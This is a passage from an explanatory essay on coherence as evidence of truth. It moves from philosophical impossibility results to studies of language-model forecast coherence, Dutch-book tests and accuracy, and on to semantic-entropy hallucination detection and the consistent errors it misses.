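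Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson gave another reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argue that Klein and Warfield compare the two sets but ignore the new evidence that comes with the added belief. Evidence of a twin might raise the probability that the detective's original beliefs are all true from 60% to 90%. The enlarged set might then have an 85% chance of being entirely true, which is higher than the original set's earlier 60%. If the evidence stays the same, though, adding a belief can never make a set more likely to be entirely true.

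### The impossibility results

Two results show that, given some plausible assumptions, no measure of coherence guarantees that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, even when other things are equal.

Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first in a 2003 book. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) gives a shorter version. Bovens and Hartmann assume that the sources are independent and equally reliable, and that their reports are informative but fallible. They also assume that we can rank any two sets of reports by coherence, and that coherence depends only on how probable the reported claims are, separately and in combination.

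They then compare two sets of three claims. The first four rows of the table give the probabilities before any reports. The last two give the probability that all three claims are true after three sources have each reported one of them. Reliability runs from 0, where a source is as likely to report a false claim as a true one, to 1, where it never reports a false one.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
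| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, given reports of reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true, given reports of reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Highly reliable sources will rarely report two false claims, so the main danger is a single false one, which is more common in set A. Less reliable sources might well report two, and that is much more likely with set B. A coherence measure ignores how reliable the sources are, so it must rank the sets the same way in both cases. Whichever set it ranks higher, the other is more likely to be true at one of the two reliabilities. Calling them equally coherent doesn't help, since their probabilities differ. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

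Olsson's result, from his 2005 book *Against Coherence*, needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. Huemer's 2006 review, also titled *Against Coherence*, lists four assumptions behind the result. The first two are credibility and independence. The third, which Bovens and Hartmann also make, is that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims. The fourth is that "other things being equal" covers only factors that can vary independently of coherence, which includes the witnesses' reliability but excludes how probable each claim was beforehand.

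A version of the police example shows how such a proof works. Suppose each witness either saw the crime and names the culprit, or saw nothing and picks a suspect at random. Two witnesses name John. The table gives the probability that he is guilty.

| Chance that each witness saw the crime | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93% |
| 10% | 60% | 33% |

Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. Agreement on one of ten suspects gets a coherence of 10, and agreement on one of two gets 2. The ten-suspect case is more probable in the first row but less probable in the second. A measure that ranked the two cases in the opposite order would rate the more probable case in the first row as less coherent.

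Some measures avoid this by giving every complete agreement the same score, but they fail in other cases. Olsson (2002) describes a case in which 99 people say a die showed one and a hundredth says it showed one or two. On such a measure, these hundred reports are less coherent than the reports of two people who both say "one", even though the hundred are more convincing.

### Replies to the impossibility results

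One reply is that coherence is a sign that the sources are reliable, even if it doesn't always make their reports more probable. In the police example, suppose each witness has a 50% chance of having seen the crime. After they agree on John, the chance that a given witness saw it rises to 60% with two suspects and to 85% with ten. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed in 2007 that, on some measures, higher coherence implies more reliable sources in a standard case of this sort. Schubert later proved that this doesn't hold in general for any measure.

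Others accept a weaker link between coherence and truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one on almost all the established measures of coherence. A rule that usually works can be worth following, but it gives little assurance to an auditor whose case might be an exception.

Huemer questions the assumptions. If we also hold each claim's prior probability fixed, a higher score on Shogenji's measure implies a higher probability. But holding more things fixed makes the result easier to get, and eventually trivial. Huemer also doubts that coherence depends only on what the reports claim. Two witnesses who each say that John is guilty support one another, while one witness who says it twice does not, even though the claims are identical.

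The witness calculation gives the probability of a claim from the reliability of the sources and the connections between them, regardless of how this debate turns out. The impossibility results show that a coherence score can't replace that information.

### A language model as a witness

Sampling a language model repeatedly is much like asking one witness the same question again. Suppose an auditor asks a model many questions with ten options each. On each question, the model gives one answer 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine options. If the most common answer is right on 80% of the questions, a single sample is right about 72% of the time.

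Two independent witnesses with that accuracy would be right 98% of the time when they agreed. Two agreeing samples from the model are right 80% of the time, and a hundred agreeing samples are no more accurate. Repetition raises accuracy from 72% to 80% by removing random errors, but it can't correct the errors on the 20% of questions where the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

The samples are independent in the sense that, with the model and the prompt fixed, one draw doesn't influence the next. But the condition requires that nothing except the truth link the answers, and these samples all share the same training and any misconceptions it left.

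Real models are closer to guessing on some questions than on others, so checking for agreement helps to identify the guesses. This resembles the reply that coherence is a sign of reliability, except that the witnesses in the example either saw the crime or guessed. A model can also repeatedly give the same wrong answer, like the witnesses who all suspected James.

Rewording a question tests the same model again, while agreement from another model can provide independent evidence to the extent that the two models' errors are independent.

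An auditor can estimate a model's credibility from its score on similar questions with known answers. Lewis had no such test for memory and could only argue that it must have some initial credibility, without saying how much. If the model does worse than chance, as it might on popular misconceptions, and a second, independent model that does equally badly agrees with it, their agreement would be evidence against the answer.

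## Forecasts: coherence, calibration and accuracy

Forecasts are the hardest outputs to score against known answers, because the auditor has to wait for the events. Testing a model on past events avoids the wait, but it works only if the model hasn't already learned the outcomes. Testing ten-year forecasts would require questions from ten years ago, and every current model has those ten years in its training data. FutureSearch, a company that builds and sells AI forecasting agents, makes this point in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026).

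Human experts are no longer an easy standard of comparison either. In a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark. When the professionals were clearly better, a bot that disagreed with them was probably wrong. Now that the two are about level, a disagreement no longer shows whose forecast is more likely to be wrong, so a test that works before the event has become more valuable.

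### Betting against a forecaster

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed treating a stated probability as a price. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins. Suppose the forecaster also gives the candidate's rival a 60% chance. A bettor can then sell the forecaster a ticket on each for $1.20 in total and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. If the forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to only 80%, the bettor can instead buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1.

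De Finetti showed in 1937 that, for any finite set of events whose logical relations we know, the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. One direction is easy to prove. If some probability distribution could produce all the prices, then every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution. So does any combination of the bets, which means no combination can win in every outcome. The converse is harder to prove but more useful to an auditor, because it means that a thorough search for Dutch books will find any incoherence.

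Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran such searches by computer. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges together. The parts add up to 78.33%, 3.34 points less than the whole. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the whole. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the gap, about 1.1 cents. The smallest change that makes the three forecasts coherent is also about 1.1 points, added to each part and subtracted from the whole. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest guaranteed profit, for bets that total one ticket, always equals the largest change to any single forecast in moving to the closest coherent set.

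Paleka and colleagues imagine a different bookmaker, whose prices follow a logarithmic scale, so the same mistake costs more near 0% or 100%. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should total 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the first pair loses about 0.010 on this measure and the second about 0.057. The larger loss for the second pair is sensible because a 1% chance is a very different risk from an 11% chance.

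Testing a whole collection of forecasts at once is rarely practical. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes that checking full coherence for a set of logically related claims is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large set. Auditors therefore test small groups of forecasts, but a forecaster can pass on every group while the whole collection is incoherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from a system that splits its work between models. Four models were each given a different sector and estimated the chance that the largest US stock-market flotation of an AI start-up in 2026 would come from it. The four sectors covered every possibility, and the estimates added up to 250%. No model contradicted itself, because each gave only one number.

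### Why incoherence costs accuracy

A forecaster who never bets might not care about Dutch books. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce gave a different argument for coherence, based on accuracy alone. In the earlier Brier score example, forecasts of 60% for both A and not-A have squared errors that add up to 0.52, while forecasts of 50% for both add up to 0.50. These totals are the same whether or not A happens, so the forecaster can know that the second pair will score better without knowing anything about A.

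Predd and colleagues proved a general result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores strictly better in every possible outcome. No other set scores strictly better than a coherent set in every possible outcome.

On a graph with the probability of A on the horizontal axis and the probability of not-A on the vertical axis, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and its ends are the two possible outcomes. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the end, 0.50. Moving the forecast to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces its squared error by 0.02 whichever outcome occurs.

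The result depends on a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. Squared error is proper, but plain error is not, because a forecaster who believes that A has a 70% chance minimizes their expected penalty by announcing 100%. Under plain error, giving 60% to both A and not-A brings a total penalty of 1.0, the same as giving 50% to both, so the incoherent pair does no worse. Predd and colleagues also required the rule to be continuous and additive, meaning that the total score is the sum of the scores on each question. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that later work removed the additivity requirement, and replaces continuity with the weakest condition under which the result holds.

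This theorem compares an incoherent forecaster with only one specific coherent alternative, so an incoherent forecaster can still be more accurate than other coherent ones. For example, someone who gives 90% to A and 20% to not-A is incoherent, but if A happens, their squared errors add up to only 0.05, a tenth of the total for a coherent forecaster who gives 50% to each.

The guaranteed gain from making forecasts coherent is also small. For a pair of forecasts that add up to 110%, it is 0.005 in total, or 0.0025 when averaged as a Brier score. The gain is proportional to the square of the incoherence, so halving the incoherence quarters the gain. If incoherent forecasters turn out to be much less accurate in practice, the theorem can't be the main reason. More likely, the same faults, such as overlooking relevant evidence, cause both problems.

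### Coherence without calibration, and the reverse

Suppose it rains on half of all days, but every evening a forecaster predicts a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day. The forecasts are coherent but badly calibrated. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can guarantee a profit against this forecaster, although almost any bet would make money.

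Language models can be coherent in this way. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model showed almost no incoherence but was close to fully confident on most items.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes many consistency checks. The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and every paraphrase of a question gets the same answer. If the questions come in such opposite pairs, the forecasts are even perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of the claims will come true, but they are useless for making decisions.

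Calibrated forecasts can be incoherent too. Imagine a forecaster who considers 200 events and gives a separate probability for each event and its opposite.

| Number of events | Forecast for A | Forecast for not-A | Total | Times A happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 50% | 120% | 70 |
| 100 | 30% | 50% | 80% | 30 |

Of the 100 claims that get 70%, 70 come true, and of the 100 that get 30%, 30 do. The opposites of these 200 claims all get 50%. The opposites of the 70% claims come true 30 times and the opposites of the 30% claims 70 times, so 100 of the 200 opposites come true. The forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated, but a bettor could make a Dutch book against every pair. A calibration test doesn't detect this inconsistency because it pools all the 50% claims and never compares a claim with its opposite.

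Moving each pair to the nearest coherent one gives 60% and 40% in the first row, and 40% and 60% in the second. The overall Brier score improves from 0.23 to 0.22, in line with the theorem. But the forecaster is no longer calibrated, because claims that now get 60% come true 70% of the time. The forecasts for A are also less accurate, and their Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22. The original 70% and 30% were well informed and the 50% carried little information, but the adjustment treated them as equally good. Someone who knew the difference would have kept the forecasts for A and changed only the others, which would have given a score of 0.21 on both.

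### Paleka and colleagues: ten checks

To find out whether coherent forecasters are more accurate in practice, researchers have to score forecasts for both coherence and accuracy on questions that have since resolved, then compare the two scores.

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. The team built up to 15 forecasters from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some of the forecasters reasoned in writing before answering. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of related questions for each of ten checks, giving each forecast separately. The team left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question, because including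 them would have made the correlation look stronger.

The table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violation of each check and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column, worked out from the formulas, shows whether answering 50% to everything would pass the check.

| What the forecasts must satisfy | Forecasting-site questions | News questions | Does 50% on everything pass? |
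|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
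| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster would fail by answering 50% to every question have the three highest correlations. This makes sense because a forecaster can pass the other seven by keeping its probabilities near 50%, while one that gives probabilities far from 50% has more chances to contradict itself. To pass the conditional check, a forecaster has to work out how much one event changes the chances of another, which requires some knowledge of both. The pattern is less clear on the forecasting-site questions, where one of the three checks has a correlation of only 0.20.

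Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, failed many of the simplest checks. Asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, it gave answers at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60% for more than half of the pairs.

### Andrews and Sarkar: stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar wanted a domain where they could test every logical relation within a set of events. They chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date from August to December 2025, showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, and divided the possible next-day returns into four ranges. These ranges make 14 events, such as "the return falls in one of the two lowest ranges". The models gave a probability to four decimal places for each event, in a separate session.

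The study covers 15 models and 365,100 answers. About 95% of the answers come from one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar used for most of their further experiments. The other 14 models gave 1,400 answers each. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per ticket, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 20 cents. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score still had a correlation of 0.91.

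Coherence also separated the models more clearly than Brier score did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. The main reason is that outcomes are noisy. A stock either lands in a range or doesn't, so a good forecast often scores badly on a given day, and luck evens out only over many days. Coherence scores are more precise because they don't depend on outcomes. But they don't measure accuracy directly, so the added precision helps identify the most accurate models only to the extent that those models are also the most coherent.

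The match may be closer here than it would be elsewhere, because next-day returns are very hard to predict. If they followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the price history and always gave the bell curve's probabilities would have a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. The differences between the models' scores therefore probably depended mostly on how sensible their frequencies were for the four ranges and their combinations, which is close to what the coherence test measures. Forecasting a war or an election depends much more on finding and weighing evidence. The returns may also have been in some models' training data, which would make their Brier scores look better than they should.

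Coherence depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. Telling GPT-OSS-120B that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" greatly increased its incoherence, and even an irrelevant remark about that morning's coffee raised it. Irrelevant details increased incoherence up to tenfold in these experiments. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated it, even though this gave the model no new information about the stock. A coherence ranking is therefore fair only if every model gets the same prompts. Random variation explained little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

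Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead. Its guaranteed losses were between 0.7 and 0.8 cents, more than three times the next-day figure. The auditor can calculate these losses today but must wait until 2035 for the Brier scores of the ten-year forecasts.

### FutureSearch: plausible combinations

FutureSearch tested nine agents, based on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 1,430 forecasting questions. The agents researched each question for several minutes before answering. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could search only a copy of the web saved before the events.

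According to FutureSearch, such agents rarely break simple logical rules, so it looked for combinations of forecasts that are possible but implausible. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade some European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. The second number is lower than the first, as it must be, but together they imply an 88% chance that Russia will invade Austria if it invades any such country, which is absurd. A language model reviewed each agent's forecasts for combinations like this and revised them. FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how far the model moved the forecasts, in percentage points per question.

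The agents' ranking by this measure correlated at 0.85 with their ranking by Brier score. The agent based on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision (0.96 points per question) and was the most accurate, while the one based on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04 points) and was the least accurate. Differences between agents were significant for 26 of the 36 pairs on this measure and for 22 on the Brier score. Opus 5's training data ends closer to the date of the questions than the other agents' data does, which could have given it an advantage, but FutureSearch tested for this and found no sign of it.

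This is not quite a consistency check as defined earlier, because the Austria forecasts break no rule. The reviewer has to know something about Russia and Austria to object to them. An agent could therefore score poorly for disagreeing with the reviewer's view of the world as well as for contradicting itself. If the reviewer is well informed, this will strengthen the score's link with accuracy.

### Why repairing forecasts helped in one study and not in another

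If incoherent forecasts tend to be less accurate, making them coherent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on the news questions. Their program takes a question, generates related ones, asks the model for forecasts on all of them, and calculates the coherent set of forecasts that a bettor would use against the model's. It then returns the forecast for the original question from that set.

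Repairing the forecasts with paraphrases improved the model's Brier score from 0.185 to about 0.175, and the weighted-average rule improved it to about 0.171. Using the opposite of each question worsened it to just over 0.20, and repeating the process up to four times did not help. Repairing the forecasts on one check could also increase violations of another. After four rounds of repair with opposites, the average violation of the conditional check had doubled. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy.

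This result is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees an improvement only for the whole set of related forecasts. Paleka and colleagues returned and scored only one forecast from each set. In the example of the 200 events, the repair improved the total score but made the forecasts for A worse. Something similar may have happened here if GPT-4o-mini did worse on the reversed questions than on the originals.

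Kotawala scored whole sets of forecasts and found gains. The study divided each set's questions among four models at random, producing 1,876 sets of forecasts, many of them incoherent. Moving each set to the nearest coherent one lowered the Brier score by 0.0137 for opposites and by 0.0048 for sets in which exactly one outcome must happen. For "A or B" questions, the score rose by 0.0027, which could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes the rise to errors in some recorded outcomes. If the records show that A happened but "A or B" did not, the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that outcomes follow the same logical rules as the corrected forecasts.

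A mechanical repair of this kind cannot identify which forecast is wrong, so it spreads the correction over all of them. It would leave the Austria forecasts unchanged because they break no rule. FutureSearch's reviewer would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot, because an invasion of Austria is the less likely of the two. A repair based on judgement can therefore add information to the forecasts, instead of only redistributing what they already contain, as a mechanical repair does.

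FutureSearch found that its revisions improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. The agents that needed the most revision generally gained the most. *The shared world model behind every forecast* reports that the reviewer left most forecasts unchanged because there were no related questions to compare them with. The forecasts it did change improved by an average of 0.0048. These gains are small, but a difference of 0.003 separates second place from fourth on the company's leaderboard.

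All nine agents improved, but this is weaker evidence than nine independent results, because the agents answered the same questions and the same process revised their forecasts. FutureSearch also sells the product it was testing, though readers can inspect every revision for five of the agents. The comparison with Paleka and colleagues is also uncontrolled, because they repaired quick answers from a small 2024 model, while FutureSearch started with some of the strongest agents of 2026. A fairer test would apply both kinds of repair to the same forecasts.

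### How far the correlations can be trusted

All of these correlations come from a small number of models. If we treat FutureSearch's nine agents as a random sample, a rough 95% interval for the 0.85 correlation is about 0.4 to 0.97. But the agents are not nine separate cases, because some are different set-ups of the same model. The interval for Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models is narrower, about 0.75 to 0.97.

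Paleka and colleagues calculated 40 correlations for single checks, using ten checks, two sets of questions and two ways of scoring violations. With that many correlations, the highest is probably partly due to luck. But the correlation for the conditional check was at least 0.69 for both sets of questions and both scoring methods, which luck alone is unlikely to explain. The surprising correlation of −0.36 for opposites could easily be chance, because there were so few forecasters.

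Both scores might also just reflect general ability, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, including contradictions and bad forecasts. Paleka and colleagues checked this by correlating Brier scores with errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined coherence score correlated only slightly more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49, but the conditional check correlated much more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.71. So at least some checks seem to carry information that an exam score lacks, though one exam is a crude measure of ability.

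Someone choosing between ordinary models can still use coherence as a guide even if ability explains the correlation, since a coherent model is still likely to be a good forecaster. Coherence becomes a less reliable guide once developers start to improve it directly. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt made GPT-OSS-120B look almost perfectly coherent, and the repairs by Paleka and colleagues removed contradictions without reliably improving accuracy. In either case, using the old correlation to predict the new system's accuracy would give too high an estimate.

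A correlation across models also doesn't show that an incoherent forecast is less accurate than a coherent one from the same model. A user with only one model needs to know which of its forecasts to doubt. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this with seven recent models and invented cases for which the correct probability can be calculated. In one case, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Some are careful and others careless, and the model has to judge each from its past record. The correct chance that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is

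0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the probability its other answers implied. For every model, larger gaps between the two went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was large, equivalent to more than about 12 percentage points near 50%, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was very small.

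As Potash points out, this is partly arithmetic, because a bigger gap between two answers requires a bigger error in at least one of them. Where the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash was usually closer to the truth when it worked in steps, while Claude Haiku 5.5 was usually closer when it answered directly. Across all cases, the stepwise answer was closer less than half the time for every model. A large gap is a good reason to check a forecast, but an auditor can't correct the forecast by always choosing the direct answer or always choosing the stepwise one.

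Asking a question several times and averaging the answers doesn't always remove a contradiction. Potash put some questions in three different wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed direction from one wording to the next, so averaging would remove much of it. More of Gemini's gap persisted in all three wordings.

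Such a test detects little in the most coherent models. GPT-6.1 Sol had a large gap in only 2 of 130 comparisons. In the 94 comparisons where its gap was very small, its direct answers were still off by an average equivalent to about six percentage points for a probability near 50%. Many of the cases describe probabilities only in words such as "usually", and a model that interprets "usually" as 90% when the correct figure is 75% can make the same mistake on both routes.

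## Wrong answers that a model repeats

A model can answer a factual question wrongly in the same way every time someone asks it, which is a simpler version of the errors that Potash's comparisons missed. The more often this happens, the less an auditor can learn from repeating a question.

### Counting meanings

Sample agreement is easy to calculate when the answers are letters or numbers. Free text is harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings with one meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, dealt with this in three steps:

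1. Ask the model the same question several times, leaving its word choices random. They used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, made this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups.

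One of their questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Suppose that six of ten samples name G12C in various wordings, three name G12D and one names some other protein. The semantic entropy is then

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Grouping by exact wording would give 2.30 even for ten different paraphrases of the correct answer.

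The full method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The simple count above performed about as well, and it can be used when those probabilities aren't available. For longer texts, such as biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

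The grouping step can separate answers that agree or combine answers that differ. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. A 2024 blog post of the same title by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake. A model asked which organ encephalitis inflames gave answers including "brain" and "central nervous system", and the method treated them as equivalent.

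Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now several generations old.

Farquhar and colleagues built the method to catch "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could produce a different answer. They excluded errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong or its reasoning fails systematically. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for the opposite case, in which a model answers a question wrongly under every rewording.

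### Errors that don't vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on mistakes that a model repeats and mistakes that vary. They first recorded each model's most likely answer to science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at random. They counted the error as consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and as varying otherwise. They then tested each detector on two sets of answers, one with only consistent errors and one with only varying errors. Both sets had the same number of errors.

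The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy.

| Model | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, consistent errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

This collapse largely follows from the definition. A consistent error produces one group of answers and so has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible score. Right answers also often have an entropy of 0, but some vary. If 90% of right answers had an entropy of 0, a consistent error would tie with a randomly chosen right answer 90% of the time and have a lower entropy the other 10%. With ties counted as half, the AUROC would be 0.45. The two scores just above 0.5 probably reflect small differences between how Tan and colleagues labelled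 the errors and how they calculated the entropy.

Their results for other detectors are more informative, because nothing in the definition forces those to fail. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a detector based on the probabilities of the words in the answer scored 0.82 on varying errors but 0.63 on consistent ones. When the detector instead asked the model whether its answer was true, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.63. The best of these detectors was a probe, a small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, though adding a probe of a second model raised the score on consistent errors to 0.87. Consistent errors therefore resemble right answers in several ways, and the methods that detected them best needed ground truth for training.

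An overall AUROC averages over all the errors, so it doesn't show this difference. With the Llama figures for SciQ, if a quarter of the errors were consistent, the overall AUROC would be 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.46, or about 0.78. If 60% were consistent, it would be 0.63. The same detector can therefore look good on one model and poor on another just because a larger share of the second model's errors are consistent.

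Larger models seem to make fewer random mistakes. Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Varying errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The larger models' consistent errors may have been on different questions, since a larger model might correct some of a smaller model's consistent errors and settle on a fixed wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model guessed.

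Semantic entropy has done poorly on a more recent model. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.4 with seven question sets in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) and found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. For 39% to 99% of the questions that a model got wrong, depending on the question set, all the samples fell into a single group, which made the entropy 0.

Not all of these were consistent errors, however. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by comparing numerical representations of their text, which can be very similar for two sentences that differ in one name or figure. The 99% comes from financial summaries that they wrote to include easily confused names. On those summaries, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 with GPT-5.4, but a version that measured degrees of similarity without sorting answers into groups reached 0.75, so the samples must have differed in ways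 that the grouping missed. The question sets were also small, with 30 to 200 usable examples each.

Estimates of the share of consistent errors therefore depend heavily on the model, the questions and the test. At the low end, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The share would have been higher under Tan and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the outputs have the same meaning.

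### Safer answers can contain most of the errors

The finance study by Zhang and colleagues, which supplied the four categories in the first section, gives the clearest count for strong recent models. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions from each of four sets. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text. For each type of change, they made three versions and compared the answers with the answer to the original. They counted each pairing of a question with a type of change as one observation, for a total of 23,170.

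| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong. Among the inconsistent answers, 801 were wrong and 1,577 were right, compared with 1,213 wrong and 19,579 right among the consistent ones, so the odds of an error were 8.2 times as high. Yet 60% of the errors, 1,213 out of 2,014, were among the consistent answers. There were nearly nine times as many consistent answers, so even with about a sixth of the error rate, they included about one and a half times as many errors.

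Reviewing only the inconsistent answers would be worthwhile, since one in three is wrong. Using only the consistent answers would also reduce the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But finding the remaining errors would mean checking over 20,000 consistent answers, of which only about one in 17 is wrong.

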